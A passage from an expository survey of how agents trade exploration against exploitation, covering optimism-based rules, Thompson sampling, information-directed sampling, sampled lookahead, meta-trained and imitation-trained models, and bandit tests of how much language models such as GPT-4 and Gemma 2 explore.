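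In control, Campi and Kumar apply optimism to the estimate rather than the action. They start from a bias in ordinary least squares, which is that any wrong estimates it settles on are too pessimistic. Once the estimates settle, the agent incurs the cost that its model predicts, which is the lowest possible cost under that model. The true minimum may be lower, but it can't be higher, because the agent is already achieving this cost.

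Their remedy is to choose the coefficients that minimise

squared prediction errors + w(t) × lowest cost achievable with those coefficients

The weight w(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than log t, so it can break near-ties between models without overriding strong evidence. The agent then acts as if the chosen model were true. Of the three systems in the earlier table that look identical at k = 0.5, the third has the lowest achievable cost, so the optimistic agent picks it and changes k to 0.642. That model predicts that 22% of each deviation will remain. If 36% or 41% remains instead, the agent has evidence that it is in one of the other two systems. Campi and Kumar prove that the long-run average cost reaches its minimum if the true coefficients lie in a known bounded set and are not among certain exceptional values.

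Another way to be optimistic is to add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward. The best weight for this bonus varies from task to task. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, tested a method called Bayesian Exploration Bonus on four tasks, and it needed a different weight in each to perform best.

### Thompson sampling

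Thompson sampling explores without a bonus. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates its belief with the result. Its probability of choosing an action therefore equals the probability it gives to that action being best, so it tries promising actions much more often than hopeless ones.

When the belief is too complicated to draw from, the agent can keep a collection of models, each fitted to the same data with different random noise added, and act on one picked at random. This approximation performed best in the tutorial's neural-network problem, with as few as 30 models. With fewer models, the agent is greedier, which can help over a short horizon but makes it more likely to settle on a worse option.

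How long the agent keeps a hypothesis it has drawn matters when a reward takes several steps to reach. The tutorial describes a chain of positions with a reward at one end, where the agent starts in the middle without knowing which end has the reward. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders back and forth. With ten steps to each end and ten steps per attempt, it reaches a given end about once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that draws once and keeps to that hypothesis reaches an end on the first attempt and learns from the result where the reward is.

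Thompson sampling is a poor rule for a single decision. The coding agent that gives UTC a probability of 0.7 would edit for UTC 70% of the time and for local time 30% of the time. It would average 1.6 points, compared with 4 if it always followed the more likely guess. It would also never run the script that checks the format, even if running it carried no penalty, because under each hypothesis the best action is to edit immediately.

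### Ten doors and a map

A small example makes this failure easy to measure. An agent has ten rounds, and in each round it can either open one of ten doors or read a map. One door gives 1 point every time the agent opens it, and the others give nothing. Each door is equally likely to be the right one. Reading the map earns no points but shows which door is right.

An agent that reads the map first earns 9 points. An agent that tries the doors in turn is equally likely to find the right one in any round from the first to the tenth, so it earns between 1 and 10 points, with an average of 5.5.

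A Thompson agent tries the doors instead of reading the map, because each hypothesis it can draw specifies the right door, and opening that door gives more reward than reading the map. Drawing one hypothesis for all ten rounds would not help, because opening the right door ten times also gives more reward than reading the map and then opening the door nine times. An optimistic agent makes the same mistake, since every untried door might give a reward of 1 and the map certainly gives 0. An agent that explores at random reads the map in only one random choice out of 11, on average.

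Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use a similar example, in which the revealing action pays a small amount that identifies the best option. Their rule, information-directed sampling, compares what an action costs with what it teaches. For each action the agent calculates two numbers:

- the expected regret, which is how much less the action is likely to earn this round than the best action would;
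- the information gain, which is how much the result is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, measured in bits.

It then chooses the action, or the random mixture of two actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gain.

| First action | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 1.73 |
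| Read the map | 1 | 3.32 bits | 0.30 |

In the first round, reading the map earns only 0.1 points less than opening a door and gives seven times as much information. The agent reads the map, opens the right door and earns 9 points. The difference grows with the number of doors. With 1,000 doors, an agent that tries them in turn loses 499.5 points on average before it finds the right one, while reading the map still takes one round.

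Reading documentation or asking the user a question is often like reading the map. Neither changes the code, so neither can be the best action for an agent that already knows what to do. But one answer can rule out many wrong edits at once, while a failed edit may rule out only itself. The comparison is weaker when the documentation is out of date or the user doesn't know the answer, and a good rule should then assign less value to the information.

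Measuring only information about the best action also keeps the agent from learning useless facts. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop whose best choice is always to show a customer its whole range. An agent rewarded for learning the customer's full order of preference would start hiding the favourite product to find out which comes second.

Information-directed sampling also did well in Russo and Van Roy's simulation of an ordinary bandit, where the agent learns about an option only by using it. The simulation had ten options with uniform priors and ran for 1,000 rounds, over which choosing at random would lose about 409 points.

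| Rule | Average regret | Median | Exceeded in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 131.6 | 154.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 11.9 | 159.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25.3 | 46.4 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 20.1 | 40.5 |
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 13.3 | 35.6 |

Without a map, Thompson sampling and Bayes UCB perform almost as well as information-directed sampling, a more careful rule, and are much faster. Thompson sampling took about 25 microseconds per decision, compared with 11 milliseconds for information-directed sampling.

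The knowledge gradient in the table scores each action by adding its expected reward now to the improvement that one result would bring to the agent's best option, multiplied by the number of rounds left. An agent using this rule reads the map whenever at least two rounds remain. It also nearly matches the optimal plan for the documentation index. If the search is worth 0.6, the index and the search score equally with four rounds left, and the agent tries the index with five or more, while exact planning tries it from four. But if the search were worth 0.7, one success would raise the index only to 0.67. The agent would never try the index, however many rounds remained, because no single result could change its choice. This is why the rule's median regret is low but its worst runs are very bad.

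### Looking ahead by sampling

An agent with more computing time can approximate the Bellman equation over belief states by simulating possible futures. Guez and colleagues do this with a method called BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning). Before each real action, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis from the current belief.
2. Simulate a series of actions, using the hypothesis to generate the results. At each point, choose the action with the best average so far in the simulations, plus a bonus for actions that the simulations have rarely tried.
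3. On reaching a history that no earlier simulation has reached, finish with a simple default policy.
4. Add the total reward to the averages of the actions along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

Like Thompson sampling, the method draws hypotheses from the belief, but the simulated agent doesn't know which one it is facing. The method keeps its averages for each history, so every simulation that begins with "opened door 3, found nothing" uses the same averages, whichever door is the right one. The simulated agent must therefore choose based on what it would have observed, which makes reading the map valuable. After a simulated map shows door 7, only hypotheses in which door 7 is the right one could have produced that history. The simulations thus account for what the agent would learn, without applying Bayes' rule inside the search.

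With enough simulations, BAMCP converges to the optimal policy for the agent's prior. Guez and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on four standard tasks, allowing at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, and it scored highest on all four. On a ten-by-ten grid with one rewarding square, it collected 32.7 points, while the tuned exploration bonus collected 10. In a maze with three flags, it collected 965, compared with 818 for the next best method and 185 for the bonus. But on a simple nine-state task, the bonus did almost as well as BAMCP, scoring 386 to its 388.

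The search can still mislead the agent for a long time if the best plan begins with actions that look poor. Reading the map is a mild example, since it looks useless until the search finds that the agent should then open the named door. The method also requires a belief the agent can sample from, and a wrong belief leads to worse plans. In a larger grid task, giving BAMCP the wrong prior clearly reduced its rewards.

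### Tests on a cart and a slope

Klenske and Hennig extended Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate dual method to nonlinear systems and tested it in four simulated tasks. They compared it with a certainty-equivalent controller, the same controller with an exploration bonus, and an "oracle" that knew the true coefficients. The first task was the two-step version of the queue, and the other three used a cart on a rail whose slope varied in an unknown way.

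- In the second task, the cart had to stay still for about five steps, could then move freely without penalty for several more, and finally had to follow a demanding course. The bonus controller explored from the start, when movement was expensive. The dual controller waited for the free period and explored then.
- In the third, the course crossed only one of two unknown slopes. The bonus controller sometimes explored the irrelevant one, while the dual controller ignored it.
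- In the fourth, the controllers assumed that the slopes might drift, so their uncertainty grew over time. The bonus controller kept interrupting its work to refresh its knowledge. The dual controller let its knowledge of the first slope fade after passing it.

The table gives the average cost over 50 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Oracle | Certainty-equivalent | With exploration bonus | Approximate dual |
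|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step queue | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.84 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.43) |
| Free period | 1.75 (0.33) | 2.49 (0.74) | 2.64 (0.37) | 1.96 (0.34) |
| Irrelevant slope | 7.15 (3.85) | 15.72 (5.20) | 20.88 (6.74) | 14.33 (5.40) |
| Drifting knowledge | 0.66 (0.51) | 1.76 (0.90) | 84.91 (6.77) | 1.62 (0.56) |

The dual controller had the lowest average cost of the three that had to learn, but its lead over certainty equivalence is convincing only in the task with the free period, where it closed about 70% of the gap to the oracle. In the last two tasks it closed about 15%. Differences that small could be chance, although the comparison is more precise than the standard deviations suggest because all the controllers faced the same random disturbances. The bonus made the certainty-equivalent controller worse in every task. Klenske and Hennig designed the tasks to show differences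 in behaviour, and they did not include a cautious controller, which was hard to beat in several of the older simulations.

### Three tests for a rule

The optimal agent considers what it would lose by probing, how many rounds are left to use the result, and whether an action is worth taking for its information alone. The simpler rules leave out one or more of these factors.

| Rule | Prices the cost of a probe? | Notices the horizon? | Values purely informative actions? |
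|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum action size | No | No | No |
| Cap on uncertainty | No | No | Yes, even if the information is useless |
| Information term or exploration bonus | At a fixed rate | Only if the designer adjusts the weight | Yes, even if the information is useless |
| Test signals, fading random exploration | No | No | Only by chance |
| Upper confidence bounds, cost-biased estimation | No | No | No |
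| Thompson sampling | No | No | No |
| Information-directed sampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge gradient | Yes | Yes | If one result can change the choice |
| Approximate dual control | Yes, approximately | Yes | Yes |
| Sampled lookahead | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough simulations |

The first test matters most when a probe can do serious damage. For example, suppose a familiar option yields 0.9 a round, and an unfamiliar one yields either 1 every round or −100 every round, with equal probability. Trying the unfamiliar option is worthwhile only with more than 1,009 rounds left. An optimistic agent tries it at once because it might yield 1. A Thompson agent tries it in the first round with probability 1/2. Information-directed sampling reduces the probability to about 0.1% a round.

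Information-directed sampling doesn't take the horizon into account, so that figure of 0.1% is the same whether ten rounds remain or ten thousand. An agent that uses it will therefore read the map even in the last round, when it can no longer open a door. UCB1 and fading exploration change with the number of rounds already played, not the number remaining.

Rules that ignore the horizon can do poorly when there are more options than rounds. With 100 untried slot machines and ten plays, a Thompson agent that wins on its first play returns to that machine on the second only 2% of the time, because at least one of the other 99 machines almost always gets a higher sampled value. The agent averages little more than five wins in ten plays, while one that stays with each machine until it fails averages 6.5. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) proposes a version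 of Thompson sampling for such cases, in which the agent looks for a good enough option instead of the best one.

With fewer options, the loss can be small. In another of Russo and Van Roy's simulations, with ten options and normally distributed rewards, a variant of information-directed sampling had an average regret of 9.8 over ten rounds. The knowledge gradient, which was given the length of the run, had an average regret of 9.2. Over 2,000 rounds, information-directed sampling did better, with 68.4 compared with 80.0 for the knowledge gradient.

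## Can a model learn the trade-off by training on many tasks?

In meta-training, a model learns how to explore instead of following rules that people wrote in advance, like those in the previous section. Researchers train one model with memory on many tasks and then freeze its weights, so it can adapt to each new task only by using its interaction history. Whether the model learns to probe depends largely on what the training rewards.

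### How the training tasks become a prior

Take the coding agent that can use a familiar search, worth 0.6 points a round, or an untried documentation index. A researcher could build a simulator that draws the index's success rate at random between 0 and 1, hides it from the model, and lets the model make four lookups. The simulator then clears the model's memory and draws a new rate. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average total reward over these short lifetimes:

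J(π) = Σ_w P(w) · E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | w, π ]

Here w is a task, P(w) is how often the simulator draws it, T is the number of rounds in a lifetime, and π is the policy, which may use the whole history.

This is the Bayes-adaptive objective, with the training distribution as the prior. The maximum of J over all policies is the value the Bellman equation gives for that prior, which is 2.433 points in this example. The optimal policy tries the index first.

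A model that learns the right response to each history behaves as if it had updated a belief, even if nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Among simulated lifetimes in which the first try of the index succeeds, good indexes are more common than they were at the start, and a second try succeeds two-thirds of the time, the same figure Bayes' rule gives. Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe such samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule.

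The length of a training lifetime sets the planning horizon, so a model trained on three-round lifetimes should stay with the search, while one trained on four-round lifetimes should try the index. But the training signal can be weak. If the search always scores exactly 0.6, the four-round plan that starts with the index averages only 0.033 points more than always using the search, and its total has a standard deviation of about 0.85. It takes about 2,600 simulated lifetimes for the average gain to reach twice its standard error.

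The optimality argument also requires that the network can represent the best policy, that training finds it, and that later tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Ortega and colleagues illustrated the favourable case by training a small recurrent network, which carries a memory state from one step to the next, to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. Its memory states came to form a grid much like the one an exact Bayesian predictor would use, with one point for each combination of head and tail counts.

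### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-option bandits, with 20 rounds per episode. They trained ten networks on each task. They chose tasks simple enough to solve without training a network, using standard Bayesian formulas for the predictions and Gittins indices for the bandits.

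The trained networks made almost the same predictions as the exact solution and, in the bandit tasks, earned almost the same reward. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the same behaviour.

The prediction result is stronger than the bandit result. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of choices, because several policies can be equally good. But in a short bandit, an agent can probe too little and lose hardly any reward. The Gittins index theorem also assumes there is no final round, so with 20 rounds the benchmark was probably only close to optimal.

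Mikulik and colleagues then compared the inner workings of the network with those of an exact predictor. For coin tosses, an exact predictor only has to store the number of heads and tails. They trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into those counts, and another to translate the counts into memory. They checked whether the first network and the exact predictor still gave the right outputs when started from a translated state. Translating memory into counts worked well. Translating counts into memory sometimes led to wrong outputs, probably because the first network had kept information it didn't need. For instance, its memory may differ after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, even though the counts are the same.

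Similarity between the translated memories is weak evidence on its own, since even untrained networks scored well on this measure in the bandit tasks. A large random network tends to map each history to a distinct memory state, which a translator can decode. The outputs are more informative, because an untrained network has not learned to use what it stores.

The network's memory has to be long enough too. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that saw only the last few rounds, and these did much worse. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode almost restored performance, but in others performance levelled off below that of the recurrent network.

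### Rewarding a whole lifetime

Duan, Schulman and colleagues applied this objective in *RL²* (2016), before the theory was written down in this form. Their recurrent network keeps its memory across several episodes of one task and loses it when the task changes. Training maximises the total reward from all the episodes, so exploring in an early episode can be worthwhile if it raises the reward in later ones. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as implicit in this objective.

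Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandits whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

| Options and rounds | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 options, 10 rounds | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 options, 10 rounds | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 50 options, 100 rounds | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
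| 50 options, 500 rounds | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 50 options and ten rounds, Thompson sampling, which ignores how many rounds remain, barely beats random choice. The trained network had learned how many rounds it would get and settled on an option sooner. Short bandits are a poor test of probing, since a greedy agent does as well as the Gittins index in the first row.

In the largest problem, the network achieved only 88% of the Gittins index's improvement over random choice. To test whether the network was too limited or the training too weak, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate runs of the Gittins index. It then matched the index, so the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

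*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) makes the belief state a separate part of the model. One network turns the history into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers describing the task. It learned this by helping to predict the rest of the episode, including states the agent had not yet visited. A second network chooses actions from the current situation and this distribution, and was trained to maximize reward over the agent's whole lifetime. After training, the agent acts with a single pass through each network and does no planning.

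Their main example is a grid with a hidden goal. The agent has 15 steps per episode and then goes back to its starting square. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the squares where the goal could be in an efficient order and reaches the best possible return from the second episode. A Thompson agent guesses one goal location at a time, walks straight to it, and often crosses squares it has already ruled out, so it needs about six episodes to reach that return. The trained agent matched the best return from the third episode.

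### Copying an algorithm that learns

Reinforcement learning across many tasks takes a lot of computation, but a model can also learn to explore by imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first failures to its last successes. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. Predicting these actions well requires the model to account for how the algorithm improves.

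With its weights fixed, the model improved by trial and error in new tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a dark room. It needed a context of about two to four episodes, because a shorter one doesn't show the improvement between episodes. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same model only on experts' successful runs, it failed to explore in most tasks. Starting from a partly competent policy, the expert-trained model roughly maintained that policy's performance, while the model trained on learning histories raised it to nearly optimal.

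The model can learn faster than the algorithm it copies. Laskin and colleagues trained one version on every tenth episode of the algorithm's histories, so that each step in the data showed a larger improvement. This version learned new tasks with less experience than the algorithm needed. But the model still depends on the algorithm for examples of how to experiment. If the algorithm never reads a map, the histories contain no map reading for the model to imitate.

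### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler training signal. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action in a task from a record of past actions and rewards in that task. The researchers can supply the answer during training because they built the tasks. In their bandit experiments, each task had five options, and the records came from largely random choices.

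The model explores even though this training signal doesn't reward exploration. Suppose option 2 is best in 30% of the training tasks that could have produced a given record. The model reduces its prediction error by giving option 2 a probability of 0.3. If it then samples its action from these probabilities, it chooses each option with the probability that the option is best, which is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under certain conditions, and in their simulations the model explored about as well as hand-designed rules. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) generalises the setup and notes that the learning target for this kind of model doesn't depend on which algorithm collected the records.

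The model also inherits the weakness of Thompson sampling. In the earlier problem with ten doors and a map, someone who knows which door is right never does best by reading the map. Reading it is therefore never the correct answer during training, and the model will not learn to do it however long it trains. Different training signals lead to clearly different results on this problem. The table assumes ideal training and ten rounds.

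| What the model learns from | What it does | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over the whole lifetime | Reads the map, then opens the right door | 9 |
| Histories of an algorithm that tries doors in turn | Tries doors in turn | 5.5 |
| The best action for each record | Tries doors it has not ruled out | 5.5 |
| Runs of an expert who knows the door | Opens one door and keeps opening it | 1 |

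Only lifetime reward can teach a model a probe that none of its examples contain, and even then training may have trouble finding it. Early on, the network hasn't learned to act on what the map shows, so reading it only loses a round. The second row would rise to 9 if the recorded algorithm read the map. The last row assumes that the model keeps copying the expert's habit of repeating one door even after finding that door empty, a situation that never occurs in the expert's runs.

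### Are these models really Bayesian?

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*) tested whether the Decision-Pretrained Transformer does Thompson sampling in practice, using two properties that a Bayesian model of their bandits must have.

The first concerns information the model can ignore. In these bandits, a Bayesian needs only the number of tries and the total reward for each option, so the order of the rewards and their individual values should not otherwise affect the choice of action. Chen and colleagues tested this on 5,000 sampled tasks per test, either sorting each record by increasing reward or replacing an option's rewards with different ones that had the same average. Sorting systematically shifted the model's probabilities for every kind of bandit and every record length they tried. Replacing the rewards did too, though they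 did not run that test on bandits that pay only 0 or 1.

The second property is that a Bayesian can't expect its own probabilities to move in a particular direction. The coding agent's script can move the agent's probability of UTC up or down from 0.7, but the average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by their chances, is still 0.7. Chen and colleagues built two variants of the model that also predict rewards, had them generate imaginary continuations, and averaged the action probabilities at the end. One variant failed every test, and the other failed all but two.

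Sensitivity to order is an obvious possible cause of these failures, and Mikulik and colleagues had also suspected it in their networks. Chen and colleagues removed it by changing the network so that order could not matter. The model then passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others.

These failures may do little harm to the agent's decisions. A test on 5,000 tasks can detect very small shifts, and in one type of bandit, a variant that failed had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling. Sorted records are also unlike almost anything in the model's training data. But the results do show that good rewards don't prove Bayesian reasoning. A guarantee proved for exact Thompson sampling doesn't automatically apply to a trained model that earns similar rewards.

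### Tasks that training left out

Laskin and colleagues included a bandit with ten options and 100 rounds in which the training tasks were misleading. During training, the reward was under the odd-numbered options 95% of the time. In the test, they reversed this. RL² did well on tasks like those in training but failed on the reversed ones. The model that had copied an upper-confidence-bound rule did almost as well as the rule itself.

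The wrong prior doesn't fully explain why RL² failed. If even-numbered options were best in 5% of the training tasks, a Bayes-optimal agent would start with the odd ones and switch after enough of them gave low rewards, and 100 rounds would be enough time to do so. More likely, the network never learned to handle the rare case properly, since mistakes in one task out of 20 have little effect on the average reward. The copied rule was safer here because it starts with no preference between odd and even options, though this also means it can't benefit from such a preference when the preference is correct.

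The theory gives no prediction for kinds of task that never appear in training. The agent's behaviour on them depends on how the network generalises, and it can generalise well. For example, Lee and colleagues found that their model could handle reward distributions absent from its training.

Ortega and colleagues note in their 2019 report that maximising an average also makes the agent indifferent to how widely its results vary, so its strategy can be fragile if the simulator is a poor copy of the real world. They suggest changing how often each task appears according to how well the agent does on it. Showing the agent more of the tasks it handles badly would give those tasks more weight in the average, which would make the agent more careful.

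### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Learning from experts has a subtler problem than the absence of probing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trains on many such runs without being given the prize's location, and learns to predict both the expert's choice and the result.

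As a spectator, the model should be certain of a prize as soon as the expert chooses. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 or box 2 with probability 0.5 each. If it then treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

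The error is worse when the agent tries repeatedly and results are noisy. In this example, the right box gives a reward 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%, and the expert chooses the right box 90% of the time. The model picks box 1 at random, then picks it again, and gets nothing both times. The table shows how the model's probability that box 1 is the right one changes.

| | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice not counted |
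|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After choosing box 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After getting nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After choosing box 1 again and getting nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the first column, each choice of box 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, while each failure divides them by only 3. After two failures in a row, the model assigns a 90% probability to box 1 being the right box.

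The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside and breaks its usual link to its causes. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't, so it contains no information about the prize. In Bayes' rule, the mistaken calculation multiplies three factors:

prior × P(choice | prize location) × P(result | prize location, choice)

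The correct one omits the middle factor, which gives the second column. The agent learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the same mistake in a bandit with five options. Their expert picked the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In one 20-round run, a model that counted its own choices as evidence never picked the best option and picked the same wrong one 19 times, although it received a reward in only five rounds. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly using the best option. These runs are only an illustration, but arithmetic explains why the first model kept picking a wrong option. When a model counts its own choices as evidence, each choice of an option multiplies that option's odds against any other by 6, while a failure divides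 them by 3, so a failed try still doubles the odds.

A model can learn to avoid the mistake if the expert teaches it while it acts. The model makes its own choice, which goes into the history, and the expert then reveals the right choice. Because the model chose without knowing where the prize was, its choice no longer predicts the expert's answer. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, and a model trained this way learns to do Thompson sampling.

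A fixed set of expert recordings is not enough to learn the trade-off. Once the model departs from the expert's actions, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. More recordings don't solve this, because the model still can't infer which hidden situation each one came from.

The two imitation methods described earlier avoid the problem in different ways. The random choices in Lee and colleagues' bandit records did not depend on which option was best. The algorithms that Laskin and colleagues recorded chose only from their own past results. If the model sees those results too, the choice adds no evidence, and the middle factor cancels.

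### What carries over to language models

A general-purpose language model is first trained on a different objective: predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people. The best possible predictor continues a text as its author would have. This pretraining doesn't reward the model for finding out facts that would help it later, so the argument that lifetime reward leads to Bayes-optimal probing doesn't apply.

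Such a model can still imitate probing. Debugging logs and laboratory notes record people running tests because they don't know the answer, much as the histories in Algorithm Distillation record an algorithm improving. Other texts give only the finished solution, like the runs of an expert who already knows which door to open. Whether the model probes or goes straight to an answer may depend on which kind of text its context resembles.

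It can also mistake its own words for evidence. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text didn't state, so their words were evidence of those things. If a coding agent writes that a project stores its times in UTC, it may then treat the sentence as if someone who knew the project had written it. Ortega and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effect should be small when observations are informative. A clear error message can outweigh an earlier guess. The danger is greater when the evidence is ambiguous and the agent doesn't collect more.

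Tests on older models suggest that their in-context learning isn't exactly Bayesian. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes, which found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral violated the rule that a Bayesian learner's predicted probabilities must not drift on average. The study is weak evidence about newer models, whose developers have used much more reinforcement learning.

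Reinforcement learning brings the objective closer to J. If developers reward an agent for completing a long coding task, a check early in the task can raise its final reward, and training can reinforce the check. But the optimality argument would apply only if training had found the best policy, and only to tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. If each rewarded run is a single task, the agent also gets no reward for any help a probe would give on the next task.

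The terms of control theory have exact counterparts in a network trained to the optimum on lifetime reward, with the network's memory serving as the belief state. A language model's actions also have a dual effect, and the concepts of caution and probing still apply to it. But nobody has specified its prior or its horizon for the tasks users give it, so theory alone can't predict how much it will probe.

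## Do general-purpose language models probe enough?

Early tests of how much general-purpose models probe used bandits, where rules such as Thompson sampling show what adequate exploration looks like. Later tests let agents design experiments, choose which other model to consult, or query a database. Models changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and some older results no longer hold for newer models.

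### Stuck on one button

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on repeated choices among five buttons. The models' weights were fixed. One button paid off 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The basic prompt listed every past choice and result and asked the model to pick the next button without explaining the choice.

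In each run with this prompt, GPT-4 either found the best button quickly and used it almost every time, or tried it a handful of times at most and then dropped it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the second outcome a suffix failure, meaning that after some point the agent never chooses the best option again. This can also happen to a greedy agent. In a test with 20 runs of 500 rounds each, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs failed this way. Some other prompts produced the opposite fault, a uniform-like failure, in which the agent keeps using all the options about equally.

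The table compares four of the GPT-4 prompts with three standard rules over 100 rounds. Each GPT-4 row rests on only ten runs.

| Prompt or rule | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half | Rounds spent on the button with the best record so far | Use of the least-used button (equal use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, list of results | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, list of results, answers in probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
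| GPT-4, average for each button | 60% | 99% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, averages, hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Upper confidence bounds | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |

Only the fourth prompt avoided both kinds of failure, and no prompt did so for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The fourth prompt combined a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, a summary of how often each button had been tried and its average reward, and a request to reason step by step. The request had to appear twice, because without the second reminder, three runs out of ten had suffix failures. In a longer test of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, replacing the summary with the raw list raised the failure rate from 3% to 12%.

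The problem would not have been visible in total reward after 100 rounds. The median run with the basic prompt earned more than the median run of Thompson sampling, because about half the GPT-4 runs happened to settle on the best button. At 500 rounds, the basic prompt was clearly behind. A good average score on a short task is therefore weak evidence that an agent explores.

### Knowing the rule and not following it

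Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024 with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Their bandit tasks had up to 20 options and lasted 50 rounds. With ten options and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the options and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 options, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models tried hardly any new options after the tenth round, because by then they were repeating whichever one had given the best rewards so far.

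The smallest model had a second fault, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They gave it a history of random choices with the last one repeated up to 100 times. The more repetitions there were, the more likely the model was to make that choice again, up to 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model followed the most frequent choice only 14% of the time but was still greedy. Frequency bias resembles the self-delusion described in the previous section, in which a model treats its own past choices as evidence that they were good.

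The third fault was failing to act on a correct calculation. The researchers told the largest model to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate each option's score and act on the result. It correctly identified the option with the highest score 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was right, it chose the best-scoring option among those it had already tried more often (58%) than the one its calculation recommended (21%).

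Reinforcement learning helped somewhat. After 30,000 updates on bandit rewards, the smallest model's coverage of ten options had risen by 12 percentage points, although it fell at first. On histories with few repetitions, how often the model chose the most frequent option dropped from 70% to 35%. A training bonus for each untried option raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%. Making the agent try every option once at the start worked best, and with this help the 27-billion-parameter model came close to the upper-confidence-bound rule. The model could evidently use results once it had them, but it didn't explore enough to get them on its own.

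### Can the models read their own results?

An agent can settle on a bad option because it never tests the alternatives, or because it misreads the results of its tests. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) studied these problems separately. To test the second, they gave models a complete record of results for five buttons and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the record got longer and as the top two averages got closer, while GPT-5-mini, from 2025, was right every time.

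The models still struggled with harder records. In one test, numbers on a screen affected each button's reward, so a simple average no longer gave the answer. GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but GPT-4 did better than even GPT-5.2 when GPT-4 could run Python code. In another test, the agent had to choose an action to suit the objects in a room. Linear regression found the best action 70% of the time, though the rewards were not linear, and every version of GPT-5.2 tested did worse.

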